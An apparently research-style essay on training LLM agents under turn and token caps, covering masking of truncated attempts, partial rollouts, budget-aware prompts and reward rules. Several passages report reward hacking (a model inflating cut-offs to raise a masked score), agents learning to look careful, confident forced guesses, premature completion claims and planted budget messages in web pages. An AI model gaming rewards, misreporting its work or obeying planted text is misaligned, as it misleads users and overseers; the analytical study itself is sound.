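$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{finishes}) \times \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{finishes})$$

In the group of eight, the success rate is $\tfrac{5}{8} \times \tfrac{3}{5} = \tfrac{3}{8}$, the share of attempts that finish times the share of those that are correct. If cut-offs score zero, the model gains by improving either factor. If developers mask them and leave them out of the average, only the second factor matters. A model that finishes 90% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right solves 54% of problems. One that finishes 20% and gets 90% of those right solves 18%, but scores higher under the masked objective.

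A model can drift in this direction by continuing without answering whenever it is unsure. In the table above, a wrong answer is penalized by 1.22, while a cut-off carries no penalty. A penalty of −1 at the cap creates the opposite incentive, because it makes any answer better than none.

The Skywork team tested all three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a cap of 8,000 tokens. When they left masked attempts out of the average, accuracy among finished answers rose as intended, but the share of cut-offs also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The team describes this as a form of reward hacking, in which the model improved its score without getting better at the task. Masking the attempts but counting them in the average gave results between those of the other two treatments.

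When the team then allowed 32,000 tokens, enough to avoid most cut-offs, all three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024. The model trained without masking used fewer tokens, so the team dropped masking. The team suggests that masking may not have helped at 32,000 tokens because, as more attempts were cut off, fewer were left to learn from.

The team also described a run that scored cut-offs as zero, in which about 40% of responses initially hit the cap. Accuracy among finished answers fell sharply over the first 100 steps, while overall accuracy rose because more answers finished within the cap. The fall could come from rushing or from a change in the mix of problems, since harder ones that used to hit the cap now counted among the finished answers.

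Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found the same problem in PPO, which compares each attempt with a learned value estimate instead of a group average. Let $C$ be the event that an attempt finishes within the cap. If training updates the model only on finished attempts but learns the baseline from all of them, the average update is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\, \nabla \log \Pr(C)$$

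The first term improves the reward among finished attempts, and the second makes finishing more likely when finished attempts earn more than the overall average. In the group of eight, the bracket equals 0.6 − 0.375 = 0.225. If the baseline also ignores cut-offs, the bracket is zero, so the second term disappears.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they removed cut-off attempts from both the model update and the baseline, almost every attempt eventually hit the limit. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Removing cut-off attempts from the model update alone gave the best result of the three, but two of three repeat runs collapsed. When they also changed how the baseline was trained, to reduce the influence of problems with highly variable rewards, none of three runs collapsed.

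### When a zero is closer to the truth

Whether masking helps should depend on what the cut-off attempts would have achieved with more room. Let $q$ be the success rate of the finished attempts in a group, $f$ the share of attempts that finished, and $s$ the success rate that the cut-off ones would have had. If everyone had finished, the group average would have been $fq + (1-f)s$. The average cut-off attempt should therefore have an advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

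$$s - \big(fq + (1-f)s\big) = f(s - q)$$

Scoring cut-off attempts as zero gives $-fq$, which is off by $fs$. Masking them gives 0, which is off by $f\,|s-q|$. Masking is closer to the truth when $s$ is more than half of $q$. In the group of eight, $q$ is 60%, so masking is closer if more than 30% of the cut-off attempts would have succeeded.

A tight cap cuts off many good attempts, and $s$ may be close to $q$. When the cap is generous, the attempts it cuts off are more likely to be loops or rambling. This fits the results in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which trained a model on mathematics in stages with increasing caps. In the first stage, with an 8,000-token cap, masking stabilized training and improved performance. In the fourth, with a 32,000-token cap, the model trained without masking did better, especially on coding benchmarks, and wrote more concisely.

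The Skywork team saw no benefit at 8,000 tokens, so the number of tokens alone doesn't determine whether there is a benefit. The same cap can stop one model while it is doing good work and another while it is repeating itself. Developers could estimate $s$ directly by letting a small sample of cut-off attempts continue.

For a coding agent stuck in a loop, $s$ is probably low. Golubev and colleagues warn that discarding such attempts removes the examples that could teach the agent to avoid looping, so loops can become more frequent during training. They give no figures comparing training with and without the mask. They subtract a penalty instead of masking. The penalty starts at a chosen number of turns and grows to 1 at the cap.

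*UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long outputs, also rejected masking because output length rose rapidly under it. Giving overlong answers zero reward, as if they were wrong, worked about as well as a gradual length penalty, so the developers chose it as the simpler rule.

### Short solutions and wasted work

Masking can reduce the pressure to rush. In the earlier example, an agent can submit a patch at once with a 50% chance of success, or check it first and raise the chance to 90% at the risk of hitting the cap. If cut-offs score zero, training favors checking only when that risk is below 44%. Suppose instead that developers mask cut-offs but count them in the average, and that the agent currently checks in half of its attempts. We can then compare the average advantage for each choice, before dividing by the standard deviation:

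| Risk of hitting the cap while checking | Check first | Submit at once | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.19 | +0.07 | Checking |
| 75% | +0.13 | +0.14 | Submitting at once, but barely |
| 90% | +0.06 | +0.21 | Submitting at once |

The break-even risk rises from 44% to about 75%, but the preference for quick answers returns above that level. Only checks that finish in time can earn a positive advantage, and at 90% risk too few finish.

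If the average excludes cut-off attempts, training favors checking even when it makes a cut-off 90% likely, because attempts with a check succeed more often when they finish. But at that risk, an agent that always checked would succeed in only 9% of attempts under the training cap.

Neither version can reinforce a solution that never fits within the cap. If a bug has a partial fix that takes 20 turns and passes the tests 30% of the time, and a proper fix that takes 70 turns, only the partial fix can succeed under a 50-turn cap. Masking avoids penalizing the proper fix, but training still makes the partial fix more likely whenever it succeeds.

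Masking also discards the attempts that took the most compute. If the three cut-off attempts in the group of eight each ran for 50 turns and the other five averaged 30, the update discards 150 of the group's 300 turns.

### Resuming an attempt in a later round

Partial rollouts recover that work by letting unfinished attempts continue. Suppose each training round allows 50 turns and a repair takes 120. The procedure would be:

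1. The agent works for 50 turns. The system saves the transcript, together with the project's files, and trains the model on other attempts that have finished.
2. In the next round, the updated model reads the saved transcript and continues from turn 51 to turn 100.
3. In the round after that, a further updated model finishes at turn 120. The tests run, and the attempt earns its real reward.

The 50-turn limit now caps the work done in each round rather than the length of an attempt. Developers still need an overall limit to stop agents stuck in loops, so they still have to decide how to score cut-off attempts, but there should be far fewer of them.

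A coding agent's environment is harder to pause than a mathematical solution, which can be saved as text, because a running server or a temporary login may not last until the next round. The system also has to reprocess the whole transcript before continuing, because its cached computations came from the old version of the model.

GRPO adds a scheduling problem because it requires the rewards of the whole group. If the system waits for the slowest attempt, the finished ones become outdated. If it trains on attempts as they finish, the first updates contain mostly short attempts, and the model may learn to prefer them before the long ones are done.

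The main difficulty is that different versions of the model wrote different parts of the attempt. In the example, the final model might never have chosen the approach taken at turn 10. The usual correction weights each token by a ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{roll}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

where $y_t$ is the token, $c_t$ is the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{roll}}$ is the version that wrote it. The system must therefore store the original probabilities with the transcript. Even small differences can add up over a long attempt. If every token were 0.1% more likely under the new model, a sequence of 10,000 tokens would be about 22,000 times more likely. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so the changes partly cancel, but correcting for the whole sequence can still produce extreme weights.

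In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated how far such mismatches can mislead training in the worst case. With 4,096 tokens and a very small difference at each one, the classical bound on the error in the predicted improvement is 1,677, although the reward can never exceed 1. This bound grows with the square of the length. Li and colleagues derived tighter bounds of 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the differences. Both are still too large to guarantee an improvement in this example, which would require smaller differences between the versions.

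The proposed remedy is to mask every sequence in which the two versions differ too much at any token. Applied to partial rollouts, this would tend to remove the attempts that spanned the most updates, which are usually the longest, so the preference for short attempts could return.

Another option is to train only on the part written in the current round and treat the rest as given. In the example, the last update would cover only turns 101 to 120, so a crucial discovery at turn 30 would get no credit.

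Golubev and colleagues accidentally introduced a related mismatch when a software upgrade partway through training changed how the system sampled tokens from the model. Scores improved at first, fell after 5 to 10 training iterations, and recovered once the team restored the original sampling. The mismatch came from different sampling settings rather than an older model, but the update relied on the same assumption about where the text came from. Developers who use partial rollouts therefore have good reason to limit how many updates an attempt can span.

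### Estimating value with a learned model

Developers can also use a cut-off attempt immediately if they have an estimate of how it would have ended. Suppose that two of the three cut-offs in the group of eight had a 60% chance of success and the third, stuck in a loop, had a 10% chance. With these chances as their rewards, the two promising attempts receive an advantage of +0.15 each and the looping attempt receives −1.04, whereas giving all three a reward of zero or masking them would treat them the same.

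In PPO, the learned value $V(s_t)$ at each point in the text could supply such estimates. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the simplest form of the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$ for a finished attempt. Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces the missing reward $R$ with the estimated value at the cut-off:

$$\hat{A}_t = V(s_{\text{cut}}) - V(s_t)$$

If the agent had a 40% chance of success at the start and a 70% chance when the cap stopped it, the first action receives an advantage of +0.3. Scoring the cut-off as zero would give that action −0.4.

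However, the value model must estimate what would happen if an attempt continued past the cap, and ordinary training may not prepare it to do so. Zhou and colleagues train theirs on the rewards that attempts received, including the cut-off ones. If unfinished attempts earn nothing, a model trained this way learns to predict almost no chance of success for an agent about to hit the cap, however good its work. These estimates are appropriate when the cap is part of the task, but bootstrapping from them would add almost nothing at the cut-off. Developers could correct this by using the bootstrapped value as the training target for cut-off attempts, ideally with some attempts that run past the cap to check the estimates.

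A value model trained on other agents may not be a good substitute. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, OpenHands Critic, on SWE-bench Verified. They used it to score the first 40 steps of eight attempts at each task and pick the most promising attempt. With Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the picked attempts succeeded on 58.4% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 64.0% and 64.5%. They suggest that such models perform poorly with agents and harnesses they weren't trained on.

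### Contextual Early Reward

Yao and colleagues propose using a language model as the judge instead. Their method, Contextual Early Reward, works as follows in training:

1. Before training, the researchers collect completed attempts at each task and run the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compares the successes with the failures and writes a list of criteria for that task, such as whether the agent found the relevant code or tested its change.
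2. A search procedure chooses weights for the criteria so that the scores agree with the test results as often as possible.
3. During training, the system stops every attempt at turn 40. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores the eight unfinished attempts on each criterion.
4. Each attempt's advantage is its weighted score minus the group's average. The tests don't run at all during this stage.

The judge's scores need to get the differences between attempts roughly right, but they don't have to be accurate probabilities. If all eight scores are 0.2 too high, subtracting their average removes the error.

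The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on 200 others, repeating this with three different splits. They compared the method with TMax, an existing training recipe that lets attempts run for up to 250 steps and rewards them based on test results.

| Training | Tasks solved in the test set |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| TMax, complete attempts | 49.7% |
| TMax, complete attempts but updates only on the first 40 steps | 49.8% |
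| Contextual Early Reward, attempts stopped at turn 40 | 51.6% |

Contextual Early Reward used 52.7% fewer tokens during training than TMax on complete attempts, counting both the agent and the judge. Part of the reduction came from shorter attempts, which averaged 37.3 turns instead of 60.2. The method also discarded only 9.9% of groups for lack of a useful difference between attempts, compared with 34.3% for TMax. When all eight attempts in a group fail the tests, TMax learns nothing from them, but the judge may still rate some as more promising than others.

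The comparison shows that an agent can learn from attempts that never reach the tests, but it is weaker evidence that the method is better than training on complete attempts. The confidence intervals, about one point either way, reflect only the variation from retesting the trained models, not from retraining them. In two of the three splits, Django, a large software project, supplied both training and test tasks, although this applied to all the methods.

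The judge's criteria came from a much stronger model that had seen which attempts passed, so some of the gain may come from that model's advice rather than from scoring attempts early. Updating only on early steps had almost no effect in the second TMax run. A run in which the judge scored complete attempts would help separate the effect of the advice from that of early scoring.

The token saving excludes the completed attempts and the work by GPT-5.6 Sol needed to write the criteria. Developers can spread this overhead over several training runs only if they reuse the same tasks. The saving is also measured after 384 training steps of each method, although TMax had already reached its best validation score after 128 to 256. If token use grew evenly, 384 steps of Contextual Early Reward used about as many tokens as 180 steps of TMax, a saving of roughly 29% against 256 steps and none against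 128.

During training, the judge agreed with the test results on only 60.9% of pairs of attempts with different outcomes, counting ties as disagreement. Some disagreement is reasonable, because a promising attempt can still fail after turn 40. But an agent trained on these scores could learn to look careful, for example by writing tests that raise its score but check little.

The cap still limits what the method can teach. Creating the criteria requires completed attempts, so a task that no agent can finish within the available limit provides no successes to learn from. Training also never continues past turn 40, so the agent gets no direct practice in deciding when a longer repair is done.

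## Telling the agent its budget

Developers can also state the cap in the prompt, vary it between attempts, and let the agent learn how to use each budget. The coding agent, for example, can submit a patch immediately with a 50% chance of success, or check it first for a 90% chance. Suppose checking takes 15 turns, and the agent has 10 turns left in half of its training attempts and 40 in the other half. If it doesn't know how many turns are left, it succeeds 50% of the time by always submitting immediately and 45% by always checking first. If it knows, it can submit immediately with 10 turns left and check first with 40, which raises its average success rate to 70%.

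Telling the agent its turn cap only works if the cap varies during training. If every training prompt allows 50 turns, the agent has no reason to learn to use the number, and it may behave the same way when a prompt allows 500. Hidden random caps also make the agent discount later rewards, even in episodes with plenty of turns, and stating the cap avoids this.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

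Lamb and colleagues write this down as a budget-augmented decision problem. The state becomes a pair $(s_t, b_t)$, where $s_t$ is the situation in the environment and $b_t$ is the budget that remains. It starts at the total $B_0$ and falls by the cost of each action:

$$b_1 = B_0, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$$

The amount of budget an action uses, $\kappa(a_t)$, depends on the resource. It is 1 per turn under a turn budget, the number of calls under a tool-call budget, and the length of the output, including any reasoning, under a token budget. If an agent sends one block of code containing three tool calls, it has 14 turns left from a budget of 15 turns, or 12 calls left from a budget of 15 calls.

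The harness adds the remaining budget to every observation, so the agent chooses each action based on the task, the history, the remaining budget and the total budget. In the experiments, a line such as "9 of 15 steps" follows each result. Once the agent exceeds the budget, the line shows zero remaining and the size of the overrun. Under a token budget, the harness also reports how many tokens the last turn used, and the prompt includes an instruction to decide the length of each turn before writing it.

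Telling a language-model agent its remaining token or tool-call budget extends the classical time-aware agent, whose remaining time drops by one unit per step regardless of what it does. A language-model agent can make its budget last longer by writing less or calling fewer tools.

In GRPO training, every attempt in a group should have the same budget as well as the same task. If half the group had 10 turns and half had 30, the attempts with 10 would tend to receive negative advantages just because they had fewer turns.

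### Forced answers in AdaTurn

*AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that answers questions about detailed images by zooming in on parts of them. Mini-o3, an earlier agent of this kind whose developers mask cut-off attempts, often keeps zooming until a tight limit stops it and then gives no answer, which *AdaTurn* calls catastrophic truncation.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a budget drawn from between 4 and 12 turns for each attempt and stated in the prompt. Before the last turn, the agent can zoom or answer. On the last turn only an answer is allowed, and if the agent asks for another zoom anyway, the training software does the following:

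1. It discards the request and returns to the last valid point in the attempt.
2. It adds a message, worded as the model's own thought, that the tool budget is used up and that the model must answer with what it has, even at the risk of a mistake.
3. The model writes an answer, which the software scores like any other. The whole attempt, including the search, goes into the update.

In the group of eight with three correct answers, two wrong ones and three cut-offs, suppose the three cut-off episodes are forced to answer and one of them is correct. The group then has four successes and four failures, with advantages of +1 and −1, so the search that led to the correct forced answer is reinforced. That search would have received an advantage of −0.77 if the cut-off had been scored as zero, and no training signal if it had been masked.

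An agent trained this way has little reason to rush, since it still gets to answer if it searches until the end. It also has little reason to stop searching by itself, so it may come to depend on the harness for the final message.

| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | AdaTurn, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe-Hard | 26.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 | 48.1 |
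| VisualProbe-Medium | 36.7 | 47.6 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| VisualProbe-Easy | 42.4 | 61.2 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| V* Bench | 79.2 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 63.2 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| MME-RealWorld | 50.1 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.3 |

AdaTurn scores 6 to 19 points higher than Mini-o3 at 4 turns and about the same at 32, a larger budget than any used in its training. The agent therefore didn't simply learn to answer early. The pattern held for a newer 8-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on VisualProbe-Hard rose from 24.9% to 45.9% at 4 turns and from 55.4% to 56.0% at 32.

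Part of the gain at 4 turns may come from the forced-answer message rather than the training, because AdaTurn's harness also blocks a late zoom and sends that message at test time. Testing Mini-o3 with the same message would separate the message's effect from the training's.

In the ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, training on the forced answer appeared to matter most. Every variant that included it beat Mini-o3 at 4 turns. Excluding the turns before the forced answer from the update lowered accuracy, and restricting reinforcement learning to the forced answer lowered it further. Liang and colleagues conclude that the agent has to learn to search and to answer under a budget together. Adding a reward for correct formatting was slightly harmful.

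Forced answers can be confidently wrong. In one example, an agent was asked which way a person in a plaid shirt was facing in a crowded park. It hadn't found that person after four turns, so it described someone else and answered "left". The reward counts a correct answer as a success and anything else as a failure, so guessing always does at least as well as admitting that the evidence is insufficient. The same rule would encourage a coding agent to submit something at the limit, but not to report honestly what is unfinished.

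Varying the budget also makes training less efficient, because a few chips can end up with most of the long attempts. AdaTurn sorts attempts by budget and gives each one to the least loaded chip, which makes generating attempts 1.34 times as fast.

### How ordinary training fares under tight budgets

An agent trained with one generous cap can become worse than the untrained model when the budget is tight. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models on four tasks, then tested them with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the full number of turns. The prompt always stated the total and the remaining budget during these tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a programming task with at most 10 turns, the shares of problems solved at least once in eight attempts were:

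| Model | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
| GRPO, full budget only | 31.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% |
| GRPO, varied budgets | 45.5% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Zhu and colleagues trace the weakness to ordinary training, which makes agents better at recovering from errors, a skill that takes more turns than a tight budget allows. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model and its GRPO-trained version the same half-finished attempts and compared their next actions. On the programming task, the trained model chose better in only 46.8% of cases, but that share rose to 67.3% right after an inserted mistake.

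BudgetMix RL draws a budget for each group of attempts from ten levels between 10% and 100% of the full budget and includes it in the prompt. An attempt that runs out of turns earns zero reward, as usual. Compared with agents trained only on the full budget, agents trained this way scored 7.5 points higher with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 higher with half and 4.0 higher with three-quarters, averaged over the four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms. With all the turns available, the two groups scored about the same. In this comparison, training on both short and long budgets did not make agents worse at using long ones.

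### Choosing a reward for going over budget

Developers who tell an agent its budget must still choose what reward it gets for exceeding that budget. Lamb and colleagues compared such rewards, training a separate agent for each model size (they used two) and each resource (turns, tool calls and tokens on AppWorld, and turns on BabyAI). They based the AppWorld budgets on how much an agent trained only for task success used, choosing six levels from the 1st to the 90th percentile. The larger model's turn budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

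They compared ten budget-dependent rules in these eight settings. Under eight of the rules, including the five in the table, an attempt that stays within budget earns $R$, which is 1 if the task is solved and 0 if not. These eight rules differ in what happens beyond the budget. In the formulas, $c$ is the amount spent divided by the budget, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

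| Rule | Reward for going over budget | Average gap to the best rule (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | The harness stops the attempt at the budget and scores it as it stands | 7.56 |
| Gate | $0$ | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | $-1$ | 6.00 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R + 1 - 2\,\sigma(2(c-1))$ | 3.82 |
| Dual | $R - \Lambda_b - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(c-1,\,1)$ | 2.92 |

The gap is measured in tasks solved within budget, relative to whichever rule did best at each budget.

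Sigmoid-Gate lowers the reward gradually as the agent goes further over budget. A solved task earns 0.80 if the agent exceeds its budget by 20%, 0.54 at 50% over and 0.24 at double the budget. The slope adapted from DAPO is half as steep at the start and would give 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50 for the same overruns.

Dual combines two penalties for exceeding the budget: one that is the same for an overrun of any size, and one that grows with the overrun. The first, $\Lambda_b$, is set separately for each budget. During training, it rises while more than 5% of attempts at that budget overrun and falls when fewer do. If half of the larger model's attempts at a 10-turn budget overran, each update that included that budget would raise $\Lambda_b$ by $0.06 \times (0.50 - 0.05) = 0.027$, and it would reach its maximum of 0.5 after 19 such updates. The maximum ensures that solving a task over budget never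 earns less reward than failing within budget, whereas under Gate-Neg it does earn less.

The growing penalty helps when every attempt in a group fails and exceeds the budget, which is common early in training on tight budgets. Suppose four failed attempts with a budget of 10 turns take 12, 14, 16 and 20 turns. Gate gives all four 0 and Gate-Neg gives all four −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Dual's growing penalty is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After subtracting the average, the advantages are +0.175, +0.075, −0.025 and −0.225. The model learns to exceed the budget by less, although not yet how to solve the task.

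### Why overrunning taught more than stopping

Gate and Trunc both give no reward for work done after the budget runs out, yet Gate did 4 points better on average. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 turns would solve a task on turn 13, while another attempt in its group succeeds in time. Gate lets the agent finish and lowers the probability of all 13 turns, whereas Trunc stops it after turn 10 and lowers the probability of only those 10. An agent trained with Trunc therefore gets no practice acting when its budget reads zero. It also appears to obey the budget in training, but only because the harness stops it every time, so its training record can't show whether it has learned to stop.

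This explanation accounts more easily for obedience to the budget than for success on the tasks. The tests count only tasks solved within budget, so better behavior after the limit can't raise the score directly. To raise it, the penalty on late turns would have to change earlier turns too, perhaps by teaching the model to plan to finish earlier.

Lamb and colleagues also suggest that the model can learn how to solve a task from overlong attempts. That can apply to Sigmoid-Gate and Dual, which usually score a late success higher than a late failure, but it can't explain Gate's result, since Gate scores both zero.

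Gate-Neg may have solved fewer tasks than Gate because the threat of losing a full point made its agents hesitate near the limit. Counting unfinished submissions near the limit would test this. Overruns were also comparatively small under Gate, so the fixed penalty wasn't necessary to prevent large ones.

Random variation between training runs limits how finely these rules can be ranked. Three runs with the DAPO slope differed by about 10 points at intermediate budgets, while three with Sigmoid-Gate differed by a few. Sigmoid-Gate also ranked first outright at more budgets than any other rule, even though Dual had the smallest average gap. A developer could reasonably start with Gate, which has no settings to tune and trails Dual by less than half a point.

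### What agents do with a tight budget

The trained agents saved turns partly by taking several actions in one turn. With a budget of 10 turns on AppWorld, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 tool calls per turn. With 32 turns, they made about 1.5 or 1.6. An agent trained only for task success made about one call per turn whatever the budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. In one BabyAI attempt with a budget of 7 turns, the agent planned its route, sent seven moves at once and finished in 4 turns.

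Combining actions is better than skipping work, but the agent then takes more actions before seeing their results. In BabyAI, one unrecognized command cancels the whole block and still uses up a turn. The risk is greater when actions can't be undone. In one AppWorld training attempt, an agent with two turns left put several deletions into a single block of code.

The trained agents also used more turns and tokens on harder tasks, especially when the budget allowed it. Without further training, they kept much of their advantage on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. Both tests used the same style of code-writing interface, so it's less clear how well the skill would carry over to a different kind of agent.

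### Stating a limit without training for it

Writing the limit in the prompt takes much less work than training, but it wasn't enough on its own for the small models above. With 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, even though it received its total and remaining budget at every turn. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its attempts.

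Some of that failure comes from a lack of skill at the tasks. The agent trained only for task success is a cleaner comparison because it had the skill and saw the same budget messages throughout training, but its reward did not depend on them. It used roughly the same amount at every stated budget. Displaying the budget during training therefore had little effect, and the agent adapted only when the budget affected the reward.

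Larger models can respond to a stated limit without such training. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) added a turn limit to the instructions for tasks that an agent performs in a computer terminal. They told the agent that the session would end at that limit and advised it to combine commands and avoid unnecessary steps. They tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash with progressively larger limits and recorded the smallest limit at which either model passed.

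Of 296 automatically generated tasks that the DeepSeek model could solve without a turn limit, 278 (94%) could be solved in three turns or fewer under a limit. Without one, the model's shortest successful attempts typically took 5 to 7 turns. A task counted if any model passed it once in up to two tries, so the 94% shows what the models could do under a limit, not how reliably they did it.

Models differ in this ability. On test tasks with ten steps that an agent could combine into one script, these two models passed all 12 runs under a limit of three turns. The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash did one or two steps at a time and passed none. No model could pass a version in which each step was encrypted with the answer to the previous one, because the agent had to read each result before continuing. Huang and colleagues also built tasks from real software with results the agent couldn't predict, and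 most of the ones that models solved needed a limit of at least 40 turns. Announcing the limit can reduce wasted turns, but the agent still needs a turn for each result it has to read before continuing.

Turn limits can also make an agent write more tokens. On tasks that an agent could pass in a single turn, it wrote about twice as many tokens under a one-turn limit as it did without a limit, though it ran almost the same number of commands. It was reasoning about what the computer would probably do instead of looking at the results. Under a one-turn limit, the agent never sees the output of its commands, so if it reports that the job is done, it hasn't checked that claim, even if the work is correct.

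*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from announcing a token limit in a controlled experiment. A 30-billion-parameter open model tried to repair each of 136 short Python functions four times under each condition. Some prompts stated the limit, and others contained an unrelated placebo sentence of about the same length.

| Condition | Repairs solved | Tokens per attempt |
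|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Limit enforced, nothing added | 53.5% | 630 |
| Limit enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Announcing the budget raised the success rate from 53.5% to 57.9%, but a placebo, an unrelated sentence, raised it more. The difference (announcement minus placebo) was −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. A countdown after every turn also did no better than an equally frequent line of irrelevant text.

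However, the model had few ways to use the information. The limit of 1,532 tokens allowed about two repair attempts, each a complete program, and the only feedback was how many tests passed. The model had no commands to combine and no exploration to cut short. Nabi and colleagues point out that an agent can count its turns but not its tokens, so a stated turn limit might be more useful.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested a more detailed prompt on web-search agents. The prompt opens with guidance on how to behave when the budget is ample or nearly gone, and a tracker shows how many uses of each tool remain after each round. According to Lamb and colleagues' summary, extra tool calls alone didn't improve results, but showing the budget could help large models when combined with strategies for planning and checking.

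An agent also has to judge how much of its budget the rest of the task will use. If it knows it has 10 turns left but wrongly believes it needs only 5, it can still run out. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict a range for this remaining use at every step and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents, skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at budgeting (about 0.35).

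### When the stated budget is wrong

Training an agent to obey a stated budget makes it more dependent on that budget being accurate. In the patch example, an agent that reads "10 turns left" when it has 40 skips the check and succeeds 50% of the time instead of 90%. If it reads 40 when it has 10, it starts a check it can't finish and the harness cuts it off. Overstating the budget leaves a cut-off in the logs, but understating it is harder to notice because the agent submits normally.

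Nabi and colleagues gave an agent without budget training a limit of 1,532 tokens in its prompt but didn't enforce it. The agent mostly ignored the limit. It used about six times that many tokens, only 8% fewer than with no limit in the prompt, and its success rate didn't fall.

Agents trained to keep to a budget are likely to behave differently. When Lamb and colleagues measured how often their agents finished within budget, they told the agents the limit but let attempts continue past it. The trained agents often still stopped in time. The share of tasks solved, including those solved over budget, generally rose with the amount the agents spent. An understated budget would therefore probably make such an agent fail some tasks it could have solved. The counter was always accurate in these experiments, so they don't show what happens if it falls too fast or contradicts the agent's own history.

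An agent could end up with a wrong budget in several ways. A developer might copy a prompt from the training harness and forget to change the limit. A web page or file could contain a line that looks like a budget message, by accident or because someone planted it. If the prompt gives no budget, the agent might fall back on the range from its training, so an agent trained on 10 to 29 turns could start to wrap up around turn 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misjudged its context window, which suggests that an agent can act on a limit nobody stated.

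Developers could reduce these risks by including training attempts with no stated budget, and by sending budget messages through a channel that tool results can't imitate. They could also reward the agent for saying so when it stops early because of its budget, so that the user could correct the number.

A correction to the budget could be unfamiliar to the agent. Lamb and colleagues fix the total at the start of each attempt and leave budgets that change partway through to future work, so their agents have only seen the remaining amount go down. If a customer tells such an agent at turn 45 of 50 that it can have another 450 turns, the agent will not have been trained to go back to the checks it skipped.

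## Early stopping in deployed agents and its possible causes

Deployed agents sometimes stop before finishing a task, and a step cap in training is only one possible cause. Developers can rarely tell from an agent's log why it stopped, but they can use the log to distinguish between several behaviors that are all called early stopping.

### Telling the behaviors apart in a log

Developers should first check whether something outside the agent stopped it. For recent Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the stop reason `model_context_window_exceeded` marks an answer that filled the context window before the model had finished. That is truncation, and it isn't evidence that the agent chose to stop. If the agent did choose, the log may fit one of these descriptions:

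| Behavior | What the log contains | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing | A submission without the agent's usual checks, and budget left over | The task was easy |
| Premature completion claim | A statement that the work is done, with no tool result to support it | The agent checked in a way the log doesn't record |
| Giving up | Unfinished work, no claim of success, and budget left over | The task was impossible, or only the user could supply something |

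Rushing is the hardest to identify from a single log. An agent that submits a one-word fix at turn 12 without running the tests may have been right to skip them. The observer needs to compare other attempts, ideally by the same agent with more turns or a larger context window. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports such a case from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its researchers saw Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 make quicker decisions as it neared the limit of its context window, but work normally when it believed the window was larger.

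An observer can find a premature completion claim by comparing the agent's final message with the tool results before it. In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, Fode summarizes a case that Anthropic encountered in coding projects too large for one context window. Each new session started with no memory of the earlier ones, and a later agent would see the existing progress and wrongly declare the project finished. A new session begins with a nearly empty window, so a lack of space probably didn't cause the error. The agent seems to have mistaken substantial progress for completion.

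Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a mild, occasional form of giving up. In very long sessions, the model may suggest starting a new session, offer to summarize its work and hand it over, or trim the work. It can also end a turn by saying it will run a command without running it, or by asking for permission it doesn't need. A user can fix this by typing "continue", but an unattended run has no user to do so.

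These behaviors can occur together. An agent that skips the test suite and then reports that all tests pass has both rushed and made a premature completion claim.

### What a transcript can hide

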